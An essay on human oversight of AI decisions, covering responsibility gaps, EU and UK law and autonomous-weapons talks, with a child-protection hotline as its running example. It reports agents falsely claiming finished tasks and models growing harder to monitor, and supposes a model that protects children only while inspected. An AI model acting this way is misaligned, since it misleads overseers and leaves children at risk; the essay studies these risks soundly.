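### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this arrangement to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, puts it.

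Blame can fall on the overseer without anyone planning it. With Air France Flight 447, it is natural to ask why the pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot switched off, because that was the last thing anyone did before the disaster. It takes longer to ask why they had so little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, or who decided that the autopilot should hand over control at such a moment. The overseer's role is to take the last human action, so an investigation that stops there will usually end with her.

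An operator is in what Elish calls a crumple zone only when they are blamed out of proportion to the control they had. Blaming the pilots would be fair if they had been drunk, and so would blaming the hotline worker if she had ignored a warning she had time to read.

### Responsibility gaps

Sometimes there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create this situation. His argument goes roughly like this:

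1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. So they cannot be held responsible for what it does.

He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

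The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whether we should try the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, the machine or nobody, and finds serious problems with each answer. If leaving such crimes unpunished is unjust, and nobody would deserve the punishment, then using the weapon is unjust.

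Matthias's first premise is too strong. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is plainly responsible when it bites one, because he knew the dog was dangerous and unpredictable. Similarly, an agency may know that a model misjudges one family in a hundred without being able to predict which ones. The model's unpredictability then counts against the people who chose to use it, rather than excusing them.

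This reply works less well if everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the developer tested the model thoroughly and the agency checked it every month, but the model then made a mistake unlike any it had made before. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as is already true of many harms. A patient may die from a reaction to a drug that had passed every trial, and we can call this a tragedy without thinking that someone must be at fault. The gap is more disturbing in Sparrow's example because the machine does on purpose what would be a crime if a person did it.

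Some philosophers therefore think the search for someone to blame is a distraction. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp describe the real problem as a control gap, which people close by making the risk acceptable. This seems to me the better way to think about most civilian systems, since having someone to punish doesn't make a child any safer. But thinking this way doesn't remove the wish to punish. The legal scholar John Danaher worries that people will look for a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment. A responsibility gap can then produce a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest overseer takes the blame.

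### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of when people have meaningful control over an autonomous system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain its two conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

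At the hotline, the model would meet the tracking condition if it recommended a visit when the boy was alone all night, and withdrew the recommendation if new information showed that a neighbour had sat with him. The tracing condition would require someone, perhaps the director who chose the model, to understand its weaknesses and accept responsibility for using it. Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. The reviewer with 29 seconds per case meets neither, because the results don't reliably follow her reasons and she doesn't understand the system.

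A system can follow immediate reasons well but miss larger ones. If a self-driving car's owner plans to get home safely rather than quickly, the car may brake and merge perfectly but still drive faster than she wants. Philosophers call plans and values like hers distal reasons, and they call reasons for a particular action, such as braking now, proximal reasons.

It is also unclear whose reasons count. If the hotline model responds to the fact that a child is in danger, it responds to a reason that everybody has. Veluwenkamp has pointed out that we can't work out which person is responsible from the tracking of a reason like that. Baum and colleagues answer that people have particular reasons because of their roles. Everyone has some reason to protect the boy, but the agency's director has a duty to run a hotline that protects him. That seems right, but it makes responsibility depend mostly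 on the person's role and only a little on tracking.

### Systems that are harder to watch

An overseer's knowledge also depends on how much the system reveals. The UK AI Security Institute calls an AI agent "monitorable" to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make leading models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The finding comes from the institute's pre-release tests of models.

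According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one leading AI agent watch another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes to plan them. A human overseer then knows mostly what the monitoring agent passes on. If that agent misses something, she lacks the knowledge that would make her responsible, however carefully she reads its alerts. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter also argue, in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

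The overseer's loss of knowledge does not have to leave a responsibility gap, because developers decide how to train their models and whether to release one that is harder to oversee than the last. If they knowingly release such a model, they take on some of the responsibility that she loses.

### Overseeing an agent before it acts

Baum and colleagues think checking an AI agent's actions one by one cannot work for long tasks. They imagine a research-group leader whose AI secretary sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dozens of times an hour. If she approved each action, she might as well do the work herself. If she only read a monthly summary, she might discover too late that the agent had declined most of her students' requests for supervision. Each refusal made sense on its own, because the students asked at short notice and the slots they wanted were taken.

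They propose that she do much of the overseeing in advance. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must hand a decision back to her. Later she reviews what it did, notices that students are losing out, and revises the agenda. For a hotline, the agenda might require the model to hand over any call in which nobody can say where the parents are. Nobody could list a stray dog in advance, so the agenda could also tell the model to hand over cases that fit none of the usual explanations.

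Baum and colleagues also separate being answerable from being blameworthy. If the secretary leaks a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have foreseen, its owner may have done nothing wrong. They argue that she must still answer for the leak, because guarding against leaks was part of her role and she had the chance to take precautions. Maximilian Kiener, one of the co-authors, calls this strict moral answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that taking precautions is already a way of responding to those reasons.

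On this view, someone owes the boy's mother an explanation whenever the harm falls within somebody's role. If the agent ignored a sensible agenda, its developer owes her one too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. An explanation is valuable and may be what the mother wants most. But this view doesn't refute Matthias or Sparrow, who were asking whom we could fairly blame or punish. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is also a separate question.

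Their account covers one person directing one or more agents, and they say applying it to an institution would take further work. A hotline is an institution, so someone would have to decide who writes its agenda and who can change it. They also doubt that present agents follow such agendas reliably enough. One study of agents in use found that some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. They think organisations should wait when high-risk work requires this kind of oversight and the technology can't support it.

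### Overseeing in layers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight partly by its results. Oversight is effective, on their definition, to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, the reviewer who raises the number of errors from 10 to 54 is not an effective overseer, although she monitors and intervenes all day.

They recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, but can't be responsible for a gradual decline in accuracy that is visible only across thousands of results. Someone who can see those results watches for such a decline and has the system redesigned or retrained, but can't be responsible for one misread scan. A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual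 obligations.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template of questions about each layer, such as whether the overseer has the right information, can notice and interpret it, has the authority to act, and can act in time. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem for the other to handle. The template looks useful for finding such faults in a written analysis, but they did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

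They also describe a dilemma that gets worse as AI improves. People who rely on a system get less practice at the task, and so lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years can spot the system's mistakes, but a successor who learned the job by accepting its readings may not be able to.

### If the gap in judgement is permanent

If some decisions will always need a kind of judgement that no AI system can have, a person has to make them, but the assigned overseer may not be able to. Someone must first recognise which decisions these are. If the system can't, because recognising a hard case also takes judgement, people have to read every case properly. At ten minutes each, 1,000 cases a day would need 21 reviewers instead of one.

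The agency that deploys the system therefore has the heaviest duties. It must provide the staff, time, information and authority that make judgement possible, or not use the system for those decisions. The developer must be honest about what the system cannot do and must not sell it for work it can never do safely. The overseer must use her judgement, keep it in practice, and say so when working conditions prevent her from using it. She deserves blame if she has all she needs and still approves everything without reading it.

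On this assumption, the system could have no duties, at least in the cases it can't judge, because a being that cannot recognise a reason to act has no duty to act on it.

### If the gap is closing

If AI systems are getting better at judgement, an arrangement that was right last year may now be wrong. In the reviewer example, her work helped the agency when the system made 100 errors per 1,000 and hurt it when the system made 10, though nobody broke a rule in between. The deployer's main duty here is to compare the system alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases with each new version, and to change her role when the results change.

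The overseer might check a selection of decisions instead of every one. Suppose a tool could pick out 100 of the 1,000 cases, and those 100 contained 9 of the 10 errors. She would have almost five minutes for each case instead of 29 seconds. It would then be fairer to hold her responsible for any of the nine errors she missed, but not for the tenth, which she never saw. Whoever chose the tool would be responsible for that error.

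The developer must tell its customers when a new version behaves differently, and should keep its systems open enough to inspection for the measurements to be informative. If a system becomes both more accurate and harder to monitor, people can lose the ability to notice its remaining errors just as they come to trust it more. The overseer also has a duty to accept that she may no longer be the better judge, which is hard when her job depends on being the better judge.

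An agency might give the system tasks that look like duties, such as reporting when it is uncertain. If the system fails at such a task, the agency should correct it or stop using it. Blaming the system would make sense only if it could have duties, and even philosophers who think a future machine could have them doubt that present ones do.

### If the gap has closed

Suppose an AI system judges every kind of call at least as well as the best worker, and requests help when needed. This would be hard to confirm, because people can do little to test for surprises. But if it were true, having a person approve each decision would no longer improve the decisions. She would either approve them all, making her signature a formality, or override some and probably make the results worse. Also holding her responsible for the outcomes would deliberately create a moral crumple zone.

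Overseers could still hear complaints, look for signs of tampering and check whether the system made the same mistake about many families. The agency would still decide to use the system and set its aims, including how many needless visits it would accept to protect one more child. It would owe anyone harmed an explanation and probably compensation. The developer would be responsible for defects, and more so if hundreds of agencies relied on the same model.

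Such a system would have a better claim to responsibility than the reviewer with 29 seconds. It would know the facts, have the power to act on them and carry out what it decided. It would seem to meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, if those conditions applied to any decision maker. But Faas and colleagues point out that most philosophical accounts reserve moral responsibility for beings with further capacities, which they attribute to adult humans and deny to computers. Closing the gap in judgement would not by itself show that a machine had those capacities.

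*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a future military robot could be blameworthy without feeling anything. It would need "machine guilt", a state that represents that an action was wrong and how wrong it was, and that makes the robot act differently in future. But software that corrects itself after a complaint may do something similar, and few people would call it guilty. People's reactions are also a poor guide to whether a robot is blameworthy. In an experiment the essay describes, a robot wrongly told people that they had lost a game, and 65 percent of them held it accountable to some degree, although the experimenters were secretly controlling it.

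Even if a machine could deserve blame, the people who built and deployed it would not deserve any less. A company might be glad to blame a bad decision on its agent and say it had replaced the agent. The boy's mother would then have a culprit that could not compensate her, while the people who chose to put the agent on the hotline carried on as before.

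## What laws require of human judgement, and why

Existing law puts duties on people and organisations and none on machines, so blaming an AI agent for a bad decision would give a company little legal defence. Many rules also require a human to take part in the decision. Lawmakers have had several reasons for this requirement, and only some depend on people judging better than machines.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

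High-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act (2024) include those for hiring staff, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

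These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. So in late 2026 no organisation has to comply with Article 14. The Act does not cover military systems.

The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can do this only if overseers catch more errors than they introduce. The reviewer with 29 seconds per case caught more than she introduced only when the system was wrong more than 7.7 percent of the time. Article 14 sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch, so an agency could give her a stop button and a training course and still make more wrong decisions than it would without her.

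A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the wrong man looks like the person in the photograph, because both people may make the same mistake.

Article 14 also has to work for AI agents that take dozens of actions an hour. Baum and colleagues think Article 14 arguably allows a form of oversight in which a person writes an agent's agenda in advance and reviews its work afterwards.

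### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract makes necessary, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rule for contracts, so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

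In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a bank had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA did not decide on loans.

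The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. But staff in Allegheny County followed the automatic recommendation to investigate only 61 percent of the time, so a European court would probably not treat that recommendation as the decision.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since February 2026, the new rules have let organisations automate most kinds of important decision if they tell the people affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and it lets ministers add detail through regulations.

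Both tests concern how much influence a person has on a decision, not whether that influence improves it. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did no better than chance, but their involvement was meaningful in the sense that it changed who went to jail. If accuracy were the only reason for these rules, they would test for the wrong thing. They make more sense as a way to ensure that people can dispute a decision with another person.

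### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined four possible justifications for such rules in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that none supports a general right.

The first justification for a right to a human decision is accuracy. But a machine may well be more accurate than people across a whole population, and the right would then produce more mistakes. The second is that people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in hearing the reasons. Many human decisions offer neither, and an organisation can collect someone's side of the story before a machine decides. The third is individual justice, the idea that each person should be judged on their own circumstances, but one objection is that human judges generalise too. The last is preventing harm to other people, as when a policing tool deepens racial inequality.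 Police officers can also deepen it, and a ban on automated decisions would not stop them.

Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Calibration alone would be too weak a requirement. If 10 percent of children reported to a hotline are in danger, a program that returned "10 percent" for every child would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The right would also have to require that scores distinguish children at higher risk from those at lower risk, and Huq wants it to address discrimination, privacy and fair procedure too.

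Huq's case against a general right to a human decision is convincing, but it does not rule out narrower rights. A person with no claim to a human decision about a parking fine might still have a strong claim to one about a prison sentence.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without congressional approval.

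US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the United States explained that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons and situations. A commander may exercise her judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, and let it select targets within those limits. A ship's defences, for example, may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, so she has to make the important decisions before the attack. Senior officials must review many other autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

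The directive is partly meant to reduce the chance of accidents, such as unintended attacks, and it requires realistic testing. It also requires the people who order or carry out an attack to follow the laws of war, which is a reason to keep a commander involved however well the weapon works. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, the department could reduce human involvement as weapons improve without changing the directive.

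### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this definition depends heavily on the word "capable". It seems to cover a weapon that can fire unaided even if its owner has someone approve every shot.

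The experts had provisionally agreed on stronger language about the human role. Their December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A human would assess the legal obligations, and states would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

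In 2025, Pakistan explained how it understood the terms "human judgement" and "human control", according to *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21. Human judgement means deciding questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Human control is the power to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. A commander who had judgement but not control could see that a strike was wrong but be unable to stop it.

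The final report refers instead to "control and human judgment". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had urged states to put "human" before both "control" and "judgment". Portugal, Pakistan and others who wanted to keep the old wording worried that the new order could suggest that a machine might exercise the control, according to Hankyoreh 21. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day.

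Hankyoreh 21 reports that the experts also dropped several safeguards from the final text, including the requirement that weapons be predictable and explainable, the limit on how many attacks they may make on their own, and the ban on using them where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects. Israel objected to the ban, arguing that surprises are common in battle and that the law requires only a reasonable estimate of the harm beforehand. The United States considered the ban redundant. Austria replied that it had been in the drafts for a long time and reflected existing law.

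A review conference then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, but it ended on 21 November without a mandate to do so. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" replaced it (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The experts will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026, but in March the chair of the talks already expected states to miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

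Most arguments in these talks are about whether people or machines will follow the laws of war better. Russia, whose statement appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) expects the opposite from autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian bus, by contrast, may carry troops in the morning and civilians by noon, and a weapon that still classed it as military would kill the passengers.

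Improving the machines could resolve these objections, but not the ICRC's further worry that criminals and armed groups will acquire or modify such weapons, because the ability to tell a soldier from a child would also help someone who wants to kill children.

### Someone who can be called to account

Even if an AI system judged as well as the best people, or better, and could explain its decisions, the boy's mother might still want a decision from someone who can be held accountable. That person has to explain the decision to her, can reverse it, and, unlike an AI system, may lose their job if it was indefensible.

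European law already gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, but it did not require a person to have made the decision.

The main objection is that the person who answers for a decision need not have made it. The agency's director can explain why she uses the model, overrule it and resign if it fails. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (MacIntosh, 2016) compares deploying a robot with sending a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into a trial. In each case someone delegates a task to an agent she does not directly control, and law and morality already have ways to deal with such delegation.

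The comparison works for responsibility, but the mother may also want to speak to someone who understands the decision and can change it. A director who did not make the decision may know only the reasons the model wrote down. If the director has no time to reconsider the case, she can only repeat those reasons. Answerability therefore supports a right to reach a person with the knowledge and power to change the outcome, which is a weaker right than having a person decide every case in the first place.

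### Dignity

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, reported to the Human Rights Council that machines "lacking morality and mortality" should not have power over human life and death. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) likewise calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The argument from dignity goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who decides whether to kill a person must recognise that a human life is at stake.
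2. Only a being that understands what it is to lose a life can recognise this.
3. Machines do not understand it.
4. So a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity, even if the killing is otherwise lawful.

This argument is about what the victim is owed, unlike the argument that soldiers must kill for the right reasons, which is about the killer's motives.

An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates ten miles away never considers the individuals it kills. If the first step is right, the crew violates their dignity, and so does much of what armies have done for a century. The crew's commander knows she is ordering people's deaths, but so does a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, so a defender of the argument can't use that knowledge to distinguish the two cases. A civilian whom a soldier shoots by mistake also gains little dignity from a person having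 made the mistake.

Human killers can degrade their victims in ways that machines might not. MacIntosh imagines that we want to arm one side in a civil war but fear that its soldiers will take revenge for old religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons that we had programmed might spare more lives and interrupt the cycle of revenge.

Dignity is a better reason for requiring human judgement in a criminal court. A sentence expresses a community's condemnation as well as predicting or preventing crime, and it is doubtful that a machine could condemn anyone on a community's behalf. If a judge read out a sentence that a machine had chosen, the condemnation would be hers only in form. But a hurried hearing before a human judge, like those in the bail study, can also be degrading.

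### Democratic authority

Many public decisions have no correct answer for a machine to find. Schneier's examples are immigration policy and the conflict between one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet. At the hotline, someone has to decide how many needless visits are worth making to protect one more child. If they count leaving a child in danger as twice as bad as a needless visit, rather than five times as bad, the chance of danger that justifies a visit rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and investigators will not visit many families they would otherwise have visited. In a democracy, voters should be able to remove whoever decides how much worse it is to leave a child in danger.

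One of Schneier's readers suggested that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best policy, and AI might find it more easily than people could. But deciding how to combine those values is a political choice. It determines, for instance, whether a large benefit to a few families outweighs a small burden on many.

This reason supports human control of the rules, but it does not require a human to apply them, and voters do not elect the hotline worker who does so now. MacIntosh goes further and argues that the rule of law calls for automation. He says officials are biased and get tired, so they often fail to carry out what the legislature decided, whereas a machine could apply the law impartially. In his view, machines would only have to do as well as fallible people, and each would need to master only one role, just as a police officer does not have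 to be a judge.

MacIntosh recognises that this may depend on seeing law as clear rules that only need to be applied. He also describes another view, in which people continually argue over what ambiguous rules mean. The regress of rules makes the second view more plausible for most of what the hotline does. Whoever decides hundreds of times what counts as "adequate care" is in effect making policy. That is a reason to publish the model's decisions and let elected officials change its instructions, but not a reason to have a person decide each call.

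Another democratic argument concerns the people who carry out orders. A president who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If machines did their work, only the machines could refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses this argument to explain why Claude should decline to help anyone seize power illegitimately. How much protection that offers depends on whether the training works and who can change it.

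### Values that nobody can yet check

Answerability, dignity and democratic authority would be reasons for human control even if machines were known to judge well. A further, empirical reason is that nobody can yet reliably check a model's values. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, perhaps without being aware of it. Under the constitution, Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers or sabotage their work.

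This reason still applies when a model tests well. The hotline model, for example, might have learned to avoid complaints instead of protecting children. While inspectors follow up every call, both aims lead to the same decisions, because a missed child results in a complaint. If the inspections stop, the model may start missing children whose families never complain. A person who approved each recommendation might not notice, but engineers who could examine, retrain or switch off the model might be able to correct it.

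How long such oversight is worth its cost depends on the numbers. Let *q* be the probability that the model has a serious hidden flaw, *L* the harm that oversight would then prevent, and *c* what oversight costs when the model is sound, including good decisions that it delays. Oversight is worth keeping if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

If *q* is 1 percent, *L* must be more than 99 times *c*. If better inspection lowers *q* to 0.01 percent, *L* must be more than 9,999 times *c*. The ratio could still be that high for a model that runs hundreds of hotlines or controls weapons, but probably not for one that sorts library fines.

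The calculation assumes that the overseers can recognise a flaw and want to fix it. As leading models become harder to monitor, *L* shrinks, because oversight prevents less of the harm. The overseers may also have bad values. A government that can correct a model could use that power to make it more obedient and less fair. So it matters that the constitution refers to *appropriate* oversight, although people will disagree about what that is.

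### Which rules would lose their basis

If AI systems came to judge as well as people, each of these rules would lose part of its justification.

| Rule | What would lose its basis | What would keep a basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Having people correct individual outputs | The power to stop a system while nobody can check its values |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the UK's 2025 Act | Human intervention as a way to reduce errors | The right to an explanation and to contest a decision before someone answerable |
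| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement about particular targets | Commanders' responsibility for the decision to use force |
| UN experts' report | Human judgement as a safeguard against unlawful attacks | Human accountability for attacks |

If AI systems came to make better decisions than people, the case for Article 14 of the EU AI Act would weaken most, because the article's stated purpose is to prevent harm. Having overseers override individual decisions would defeat that purpose once they caused more harm than they prevented. The case for Article 22 of the GDPR would weaken less, since a person refused a loan by an excellent system may still want to know why and to dispute the decision. But a second, independent system might find errors in her case better than an employee could, and the employee's role would then be to take responsibility for the result.

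The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but states have not adopted one. If such weapons became able to recognise a surrender, a full ban could still be justified, but its supporters would have to rely on arguments about dignity and the danger that the weapons will spread.

These rules will not lapse automatically when the reasons for them weaken. An agency might have to keep paying reviewers whose changes made its decisions worse, because the law still required human review. Legislators could reasonably accept some extra mistakes to have a person decide prison sentences. Accepting them would be harder to justify at a child-protection hotline, where a mistake can leave a child in danger.
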